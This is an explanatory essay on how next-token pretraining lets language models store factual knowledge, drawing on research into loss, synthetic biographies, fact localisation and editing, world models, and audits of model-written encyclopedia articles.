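# What language models learn about the world from predicting human text, and where untrue text misleads them

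## Next-word prediction and reference knowledge: the question stated

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first go through a long stage of training called next-word pretraining. In this stage, a training program runs through trillions of words, most of them written by people, and repeatedly adjusts the model to predict those words better. The model is not given a list of facts, but after training it can complete sentences about capitals, boiling points and the dates of battles. Its answers are often correct and sometimes false, and it gives both in the same tone. How does learning to predict text enable a model to state facts? And how far do its statements deserve the trust that readers give an encyclopedia?

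### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can take in or produce.

At each position in a document, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The prediction is the whole list of probabilities, including one for "Paris", one for "Lyon" and one for "the". Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of an entire text. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), an early investigation of the facts that language models hold, sets out this calculation.

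The training program then compares the prediction with the token that the writer actually put next. The penalty, called the prediction loss or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a document of N tokens the penalties add up to

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

where x_i is the token at position i and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (billions of them, in a large model). *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the same formula averaged over the whole training corpus. Training consists of changing the weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers L. Even the opening word of a document can enter the sum: as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, developers often put a special marker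 at the start of each document, which gives the model something to predict the first word from.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of loss is the bit. Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" and, early in training, gives "Paris" a probability of 1/1024. Since 1024 is 2 to the power of 10, the loss on that token is 10 bits. Later in training the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2, and the loss is 1 bit. That is a reduction of 9 bits each time the sentence appears. Researchers also express the average loss per token as perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss. A loss of 10 bits corresponds to a random choice among 1024 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1 bit to a random choice between two.

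A well-trained model can give "Paris" a probability of only 1/2 after "The capital of France is", even though the capital is certainly Paris, because some writers continue with "a", as in "The capital of France is a city on the Seine". Suppose half the documents have "Paris" at this point and half have "a". A model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "Paris" 9/10 and "a" 1/10 has a loss of only 0.15 bits on the first kind of document but 3.32 bits on the second, or 1.74 bits on average. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows that context in the text, regardless of whether the sentences are true.

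*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments on ordinary web text in which people predicted the next token less well than even small models such as GPT-2-large, measured by both first-guess accuracy and perplexity. People can know a fact and still predict text poorly. Someone who knows the capital of France, for example, has had no practice at estimating how often a writer will choose "Paris" over "a".

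A trained model produces text by repeating the prediction step, but *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that the preceding text comes from a different source than in training. During training, the model predicts each token from the real document up to that point, even where it would have chosen different tokens itself. In use, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result, so a false word early in an answer becomes part of the context for everything after it.

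### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this model as approximating the distribution of the text in its training corpus, a task statisticians call density estimation. A base model continues documents and does not, by itself, answer a user's questions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates this with the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. A question followed directly by its answer, with no marked change of speaker, is not a very likely piece of text. But play scripts and interviews are common, so developers can precede the question with a short script in which a knowledgeable assistant has already answered a few others. An answer is then the likely continuation.

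Modern assistants depend less on such framing because developers train them further, in a stage called post-training. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training these models on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn a reward if they pass a check. Post-training alters the same weights that encode what the model learned before, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the idea that it merely adds a filter on top of an unchanged store of knowledge.

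By volume of text, pretraining dwarfs the rest. The Olmo 3 base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion, less than one percent of that. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same source has 8 trillion against 37.5 billion. Time gives a less lopsided picture: of the roughly 56 days that the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took, about 9 went to post-training, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. (Token counts for different models compare only roughly. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion tokens for its model, some of which span several words, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers in its comparison.)

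Pretraining and post-training are also not cleanly separated. Between them, the Olmo 3 team added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A base model trained this way has already seen a good deal of assistant-style text, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what training on raw human writing alone would produce.

An assistant may also search the web or quote from documents that its user supplies, which can hide what the model itself has learned. Lin cites a test on which GPT-4's factual accuracy rose by between 32.6 and 49.0 percent once its prompt included retrieved material, with no change to the model. Finding out what prediction alone teaches therefore requires looking at parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its weights without search or documents. Even then, a single answer does not show how much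 probability the model gave it. If "Paris" has a probability of 1/2, software that always takes the most likely token may print it every time, while software that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print it about half the time.

### What counts as reference knowledge

Reference works (encyclopedias, dictionaries and textbooks) are the obvious standard of comparison. We can call their contents reference knowledge, which differs from other writing in four ways.

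- It is checkable: a reader could find out whether the statement holds.
- The writer puts it forward as true, and not as a story, a joke or an order.
- It has a place under a subject, where a reader would look for it.
- A reader can trace it to a source.

Truth is deliberately left off the list, because a mistake in an encyclopedia still has all four marks. Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to read "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". In the policy's wording of April 2024, an editor who feels certain of something must still find it in a reliable published source before adding it. The four marks describe a way of handling statements that tends to keep false ones out, but they don't guarantee that a given statement is true, or that a model that has learned from the resulting text will be right about it.

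A recipe is a borderline case. Most of it fails, because an instruction such as "bake for forty minutes" is neither true nor false. Often, though, the instruction only needs to be reworded as a statement. Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not excludes cookbooks and how-to guides, but it shows how to reword an instruction. "Do not give aspirin" becomes a report that the World Health Organization advises against it. Similarly, "bakers usually leave this loaf in the oven for forty minutes" passes.

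Suppose a character in a novel swears that the moon is made of cheese. Someone who quotes that line isn't claiming it is true of the world, but the claim that the character says it on a certain page has all four marks. The quotation marks and the author's name show which claim is being made, and a language model processes them as a few more tokens among the rest.

A widely believed myth is a harder case. Many people believe that humans use only ten percent of their brains. The claim is false, but it is checkable, people assert it in earnest, it belongs under neurology, and anyone can trace it to self-help books. It would therefore pass if any source satisfied the fourth mark, so that mark must require more. Wikipedia's policy calls for sources with a reputation for checking facts, and several good ones for a surprising claim. This standard excludes the myth but admits the statement that many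 people believe it. The case matters because a corpus collected from the web contains the self-help books as well as the neurology.

A true theorem that no one has written down is not yet reference knowledge, though it could one day have all four marks. It has no source, and Wikipedia's no original research policy would exclude it even if an editor had the proof. The policy does allow routine calculations, such as working out a person's age at death from two published dates. Reference knowledge therefore covers what people have published, plus a few easy inferences from it, and leaves out many truths.

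Whether a model can have knowledge of this kind depends on what counts as knowledge, and philosophers disagree about that. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five definitions to language models. The least demanding, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, makes knowledge a true belief, where a belief has to fit with others, so a lucky guess does not count. Petroni and colleagues used a practical test, in which a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Shanahan objects to saying that a model "knows" things. He argues that having "Burundi" as the likely next word after "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies to the south of Rwanda, and that a bare model cannot check its words against anything outside them. But he allows that a model can "contain" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. That sense is enough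 here, so a model holds a piece of reference knowledge if it can produce the statement when someone asks for it. The statement comes without its source, which the person who asks has to find elsewhere.

### Truth, common talk and the next words of a document

Shanahan gives three prompts that a model completes in the same way, by giving a high probability to the words that usually follow. It continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", which is a fact about the real world. When the prompt is about where the hobbit Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, the likely continuation is "the Shire", which is true only in Tolkien's novels. "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star", which is correct only as the wording of a rhyme.

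A model that trains on human text might be learning what is true, what people say, or what the document in front of it will say next. For the capital of France, all three lead to "Paris", but they differ on what share of their brains people use. The true answer is nearly all of it, though the popular answer is ten percent. If the question appears in an advertisement for a memory course, under the headline "Unlock the other 95 percent!", the next words will probably be "five percent".

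Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the advertisement's actual next words. Suppose one model uses the hint in the headline and gives "five" a probability of 1/2, while another relies on neurology and gives it 1/64. If the next token is "five", the first model's loss is 1 bit and the second's is 6. In a neurologist's article on brain myths, the second model could easily have the lower loss, because knowledge of the subject would help predict the text. Where the context gives few hints, knowing what people commonly say helps, since the popular answer is then often the most likely one. The loss has no separate term for truth, so knowing what is true lowers it only to the extent that the documents contain true statements.

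### From "the text states facts" to "the answers are true"

Anyone who uses a language model as a reference work relies, knowingly or not, on an argument something like this:

1. Human text states facts.
2. To lower the prediction loss, a model has to store those facts.
3. What the model has stored, a user can get out again.
4. The text is mostly true and complete, or its faults cancel.
5. So the model's answers are true.

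The capital of France is an easy case for the argument. Thousands of documents name Paris as the capital, and hardly any name Lyon. Each time the fact appears, knowing the right word lowers the model's prediction loss by 9 bits. When a user types the beginning of a sentence about the capital, the model completes it correctly. According to the argument, the rest of what models state works in much the same way.

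Step 2 is strongly worded, and *PretrainRL* uses stronger wording still, saying that next-token prediction "compels" a base model to take in factual knowledge along with grammar and meaning. But a model might predict text fairly well using grammar, style and loose association while storing few facts. Whether this happens depends on how weights come to store a fact. Step 3 is a separate claim because a model might store a fact but produce it only for some wordings of a question. Petroni and colleagues found that their results changed with the wording of the fill-in-the-blank sentence, so they called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew.

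Neither of those steps depends on the text being true. They would work equally well on false text, which a model could store and repeat accurately. The connection to the world depends on step 1 and, above all, on step 4. Step 4 is defensible if it means that errors are few, or that they scatter. If people who get a date wrong each give a different wrong date, the right date can still be the most common one. Nobody defends the stronger claim that the text is true, and Kalai and colleagues take it for granted that a large corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The word "complete" is there because a model may also face questions whose answers were written down only once or not at all.

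Step 5 also needs a fair reading. The conclusion to test is that a model's answers are about as reliable as the entry a reader would otherwise have looked up. It would be odd to require a model to be free of error when no reference work is. Training on answers that someone has marked correct might also make a model this reliable, in a way that depends less on the truth of the original text.

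## How predicting the next word stores facts and structure

According to step 2 of the argument, a model has to store facts to lower its prediction loss. This is hard to test on web text because nobody knows how many facts it contains or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on controlled training experiments, by generating biographies of fictional people. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". Five more sentences give her birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work.

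### The error that remains after grammar

A program draws each detail at random from a fixed list, so a reader who doesn't know Anya can't work out her birthday. A model that trains on thousands of these biographies first learns what they have in common, such as that a month follows "was born on" and that only certain universities appear. At that stage it can write a well-formed biography with all the details wrong. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the length of each list, so we can calculate how much loss remains at that stage.

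| Detail | Possible values | Loss if the model knows only the list |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 bits |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 bits |
| University | 300 | 8.2 bits |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 bits |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 bit |

Before rounding, these add up to 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. The wording adds another 43 bits or so of loss, since each sentence uses one of 50 templates and the six sentences come in random order. The program chooses the wording afresh for every copy, so training cannot reduce that part. Apart from learning which names occur, the model can lower the loss further only by connecting Anya's name with her details.

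In real text, a model can remove part of the loss on many facts by guessing, without storing the facts. For example, it could give "German" a high probability after "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" just from the look of the name, even if it had stored nothing about Merkel. Such guesses help little with arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

The saving also depends on repetition. Learning a birthday that appears in one document can lower the total loss over trillions of tokens by at most 16 bits, while learning one that appears in ten thousand documents can lower it by up to 160,000 bits. A model has a limited number of weights, and training adjusts them toward whatever lowers the total loss most. Step 2 is therefore most plausible for facts that are hard to guess and that many people have written down.

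The average loss per token is a poor measure of how many facts a model has stored, because most of the text in a biography, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", isn't specific to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the loss over only the tokens for names and details.

### How facts arrive during training

Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies of the same sort and tracked the loss on the personal details. The loss fell quickly to about the level of a model that knows only the lists, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model learned about individuals. During the plateau, the model formed the connections that later carried information from a person's name to the position where it had to predict a detail. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more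 often than others. As the models learned about people in the training text, they also began to give confident but false details about people who weren't in it.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied the same process in a model training on ordinary text. The researchers inserted encyclopedia-style passages about invented subjects into the training of OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the facts in it rose a little, then fell as training continued on other documents. The gains added up only if the passage appeared again before the last gain had faded. The model forgot the facts faster when the repeated passages were exact copies than when they were paraphrases. A model may therefore retain almost nothing of a fact that appears too rarely,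 even though knowing it would lower the loss each time it appeared.

### Where the weights hold a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds two things to each vector:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

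Here x is the vector for token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, the only part of the network that brings in information from other tokens. The term m comes from the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

Feed-forward sublayers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a kind of memory. Leaving out some small terms, the sublayer computes

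$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The sublayer compares the incoming vector with every key, and the function f turns each result into a coefficient, which is zero where there is no match. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In an idealised example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one unit of the network is active when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between them stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

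Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 pieces of text that best matched each key. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most was the next word in its key's best-matching text for up to 3.5 percent of memories, against 0.0004 percent by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every single memory in it. The patterns mostly involved wording and topic, so the experiment supports the idea of a memory but doesn't show a separate memory for each fact.

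Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a particular fact enters a model's computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the model undisturbed and record every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" a much less likely prediction. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded vectors. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

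Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention contributions only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name. To test this, they altered a feed-forward matrix so that the key for the Space Needle mapped to Paris. This kind of edit worked on nearly every fact they tried, so feed-forward matrices can store false statements as well as true ones.

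An edit can override a fact without changing the place where tracing finds it, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts that the model GPT-J could complete. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit there worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer where editors usually intervene, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

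An account of how feed-forward layers store facts about the Space Needle also has to explain why the same name leads to "Seattle" in one sentence and to an architect in another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models combine the subject and the relation in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe this process in three steps.

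1. Early feed-forward sublayers add many facts and associations about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to pick one attribute out of the subject's vector, here "Apple".

The researchers converted a subject's vector into a ranking of words to see what it contained. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off early feed-forward sublayers cut that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent. In the last step, the model's answer was already the top word in the output of attention at the final token for 68.2 percent of queries. The same word ranked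 about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was picking out the answer and not just copying the vector across.

Later work has kept much of this outline but made the account of storage more complicated. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that factual recall uses several separate mechanisms, none sufficient alone, whose contributions add up to the right answer. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the two sites that Meng and colleagues had identified, one at the subject and one at the end of the prompt, in every text-only model it tested. In models that developers had built on top of those text models to take images as well, only the later site was active when the subject appeared in a picture. The weights still held the facts, but a picture did not trigger the usual process for recalling them.

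The role of the feed-forward sublayers is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed it for GPT models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* but found that early attention contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. They tested 100 facts per model, and one of their methods did not show the effect. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward sublayers and found that, with enough training, the smaller network stored about as much per weight as the full one.

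In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers must process a name for a model to answer correctly. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed her name through a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers the vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, and in about 80 percent of cases the researchers found a second, deeper set of layers that also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use these second sets. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". There is much better evidence that the weights store facts than there is for where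 they store any given fact.

### One wording or five

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to answer questions about it. In the simplest version of the biography experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 people. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model could complete the biographies it had trained on, but it usually failed when asked questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports its accuracy as 9.7 percent. When each person had five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96.6 percent. With a single wording, neither a larger model nor longer training solved the problem.

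When the wording of the biographies varied, the model learned to predict a person's details from the name, and Allen-Zhu and Li could read those details almost directly from the vectors at the name. With one fixed wording, the model tied the details to the whole sequence of words in the biography, and a question contains the name but not those other words.

The failure is probably milder on the web, where facts about famous people are worded in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about the rest, who had only one each. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training helped too. Even with one biography each, accuracy reached 86.6 percent on people whose questions were not in the training data. Facts are most at risk when the corpus words them only one way and they are unlike any the model was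 trained to retrieve.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important documents before training, and say that a small model can do this well enough. In their 2024 experiments, they had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography. Training on these took up hardly any extra model capacity, although Llama 2 sometimes invented content. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tests rewriting on real text. It compares training ten times on the same original passages with training once on each of ten rewrites. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model answered about 24 percent correctly after training on the repeated originals and about 29 percent after training on the rewrites. The gain is much smaller than with the biographies, as one would expect if ordinary pretraining had already supplied some variety.

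### How much knowledge fits

Invented biographies also make it possible to measure how much a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) define a capacity ratio, the number of bits a model has learned for each of its P weights:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\Big[(\log_2 N_0 - L_1) + (\log_2 S_0 - L_2)\Big]$$

N is the number of people in the data, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ the number of possible combinations of personal details. L₁ and L₂ are the average losses per person on the name and on the details, in bits. A model that has learned only the lists has an L₂ of log₂ S₀, so the second bracket is zero. A model that has learned every detail has an L₂ of zero, so each person's details add 47.6 bits. With ten million people, learning which names occur adds another 4 bits per person, which brings the total to about 516 million bits.

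Models with between 1 million and 500 million weights peaked at about 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width, and none went above 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, storing the facts about those ten million people would take about 260 million weights. Reaching 2 bits took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the peak was about 1 bit. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a corpus can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model might see the capital of the United States stated 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia, and a million times in one pass through a large web crawl.

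Allen-Zhu and Li go on to estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together. They measured the figure of 2 bits per weight carefully, but they are guessing how much knowledge the texts contain. They put the two collections at up to 20.5 billion words and believe these hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. The estimate also assumes that the model sees every fact enough times in training, and an encyclopedia may state an obscure fact only once.

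Most web text isn't encyclopedic, and training on it can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When only one training token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker before each useful biography reduced the drop in capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page could serve the same purpose. The model learned to favor the marked text without being told to, because the facts in the junk rarely recurred and remembering them did less to lower the prediction loss.

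Other methods give different estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Morris and colleagues that models memorise about 3.6 bits of training data in general per weight. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, in 100 passes. This is far more than the estimate of 7 billion. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different collections of facts and different amounts of repetition, but the gap is a reason not to treat it as settled that a small model could hold an encyclopedia.

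### Maps, boards and shortcuts

Unlike the details in the invented biographies, many real facts depend on one another. If Lyon is south of Paris and Marseille is south of Lyon, then Marseille is south of Paris. A model that stored rough positions for the three cities could predict all three statements, and many more about distances, climates and train journeys, without storing each one. Because a model's capacity is limited, training should favour compact structure that helps predict a lot of text.

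*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for such structure in the Llama 2 models. The researchers gave the models the names of thousands of places and recorded the internal vectors. They then fitted a probe, in this case a simple linear function that turns a vector into a latitude and longitude. The probe located places that had not been used to fit it, often well enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. When the researchers held out all the places in a region, the probe was less accurate but still did much better than chance. A similar probe recovered dates, such as the years in which historical figures died. These results show that the information was present in the vectors, but a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Researchers use the same kind of probe to look for a difference between true and false statements.

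Board games allow a stricter test. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A probe applied to the model's vectors classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate below 2 percent, compared with about 25 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the vectors to represent a different position, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. This is better evidence than a map alone because it shows that the model uses the board state to predict moves.

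Such structure may still be a collection of shortcuts that together resemble a map or a board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interpretability study, examined individual units in the Othello model. Many of them seemed to apply narrow rules, each covering one part of the board and a few arrangements of pieces. Together the rules gave the right board state nearly all the time, but the study found nothing that looked like one general procedure for turning over pieces.

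*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the objection by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always chose legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Forcing the models to take detours made many of their routes fail. Models trained on random journeys did better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random journeys include turns that a sensible driver never takes.

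The taxi models had learned enough about the city to predict the journeys in their data, and learning more would have improved those predictions little. The same is probably true of language models trained on text. Their knowledge of a subject should be most reliable for the connections that writers commonly make, and less reliable when a question requires unusual ones.

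## How much of an encyclopedia a model holds

Step 3 of the argument is that a user can retrieve whatever a model has stored. Nobody can check this by reading the weights, because they contain no index of facts. Researchers instead ask the model questions or check text it has written, and the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

### Recall or an educated guess

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues tested several models on fill-in-the-blank sentences about 34,039 facts from Wikidata. The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of them. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. The two next-word models in the test scored 18.3 and 8.9 percent, but they had trained on about 100 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion, so these scores are weak evidence about which kind of training stores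 more facts.

A program that gave the most common answer to each kind of question would have scored 22.0 percent on the same test. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that BERT was mostly doing something similar. They built a second test with the same 41 kinds of question, but made all the answers to each kind equally common. BERT's score fell from 30.4 percent on the old test to 16.5 percent on the new one. For each kind of question on the new test, BERT's five most frequent answers made up 52 percent of its predictions, while the five most common right answers covered only 8 percent of the facts.

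Cao and colleagues also looked at why some wordings worked better than others. When tested on where people had worked, BERT got 11.0 percent right with "x used to work in y" and 40.3 percent right with "x was born in y". Although the second wording is about birthplace, it scored better because the cities that BERT tends to produce after "was born in" happened to match the answers in the test.

This is a good objection to the 2019 score, but it doesn't show that BERT had stored nothing. On the evenly spread test, repeating one answer for each kind of question would score about 1.7 percent, and BERT scored nearly ten times that. Some of the difference may come from hints in the names, as with "German" for Angela Merkel, but some is probably recall.

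Tests can also underestimate what a model knows. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a model that answered "marble" when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of. The answer key had "Tuckahoe marble", so strict matching counted the answer as wrong. When the researchers restricted Llama 3.1 70B to a list of candidate answers in standard wording, its F1 score on 19,137 questions rose from 32.3 to 46.0 percent. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. The gain probably overstates how much knowledge strict matching had hidden, because the list contained only answers of the right kind and so ruled out many mistakes in advance.

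### An encyclopedia from the weights alone

A list of questions covers only what someone thought to ask, so Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had the models generate the subjects. Each model first wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects, then wrote articles about those subjects, and so on. Software discarded links that were too general for an article, such as "engineer", and merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". The models had no access to search or documents. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on set topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

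An earlier project, GPTKB, expanded outward in the same way to collect 101 million short statements about 2.9 million subjects. LLMpedia's articles are closer to what people read but harder to check. Saeed and Razniewski audited a sample in three steps.

1. A second language model, the judge, extracts up to ten separate factual claims from an article.
2. A program fetches evidence using only the name of the subject, so that the article can't influence what it finds.
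3. The judge compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient.

The evidence came from the subject's Wikipedia article or, where there was none, from 133 approved web domains, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini and uses "unverifiable" for claims the judge labelled "insufficient".

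| Sample of articles | Subjects checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, against Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| One link from the start, against Wikipedia | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from the start, against Wikipedia | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Not in Wikipedia, against other websites | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

An unverifiable claim isn't necessarily false. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the public website that hosts the articles, gives the example of a GPT-5 mini article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and didn't address the other six. Other websites supported five of those. A human-written article would also contain claims that this audit counts as unverifiable, since two books about the same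 person rarely contain the same details.

However, a low refuted rate isn't good evidence that the unverifiable claims are true. If the model invents a detail about a minor engineer, probably no website contradicts it, so for obscure subjects the refuted rate would stay low whether the model was remembering or inventing. Saeed and Razniewski argue in the main paper that the model does not assert more falsehoods as it moves away from its starting point, and that the evidence for checking its claims runs out, but the refuted rate can't show that. The companion paper more cautiously allows that the unverifiable claims may be rare knowledge or plausible invention, and warns that some of the subjects may not exist. For the random sample, the audit establishes only that between 68 and 99 percent of the claims are true.

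Even these limits depend on the judge, GPT-4.1 nano, which is another small model. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts on the Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and 30 on the other websites. The annotator agreed with between 87.9 and 93.9 percent of the supported and insufficient verdicts, and the disagreements largely cancelled out. That is adequate for the 68.4 percent figure but less reassuring for the 1.2 percent refuted rate, because supported verdicts are much more common than refuted ones. If the evidence actually contradicted one in 33 of the supported claims, the refuted rate would rise from 1.2 to about 3.3 percent.

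Saeed and Razniewski also point out that 68.4 percent is more than 21 percentage points below GPT-5 mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. I would not rely on this comparison, because the two numbers measure different things.

MMLU lists the right answer among the options, whereas in the audit the model has to produce each claim itself and loses credit when Wikipedia doesn't cover it. Of the claims that the evidence confirmed or refuted, 97.1 percent were right, which is higher than the MMLU score.

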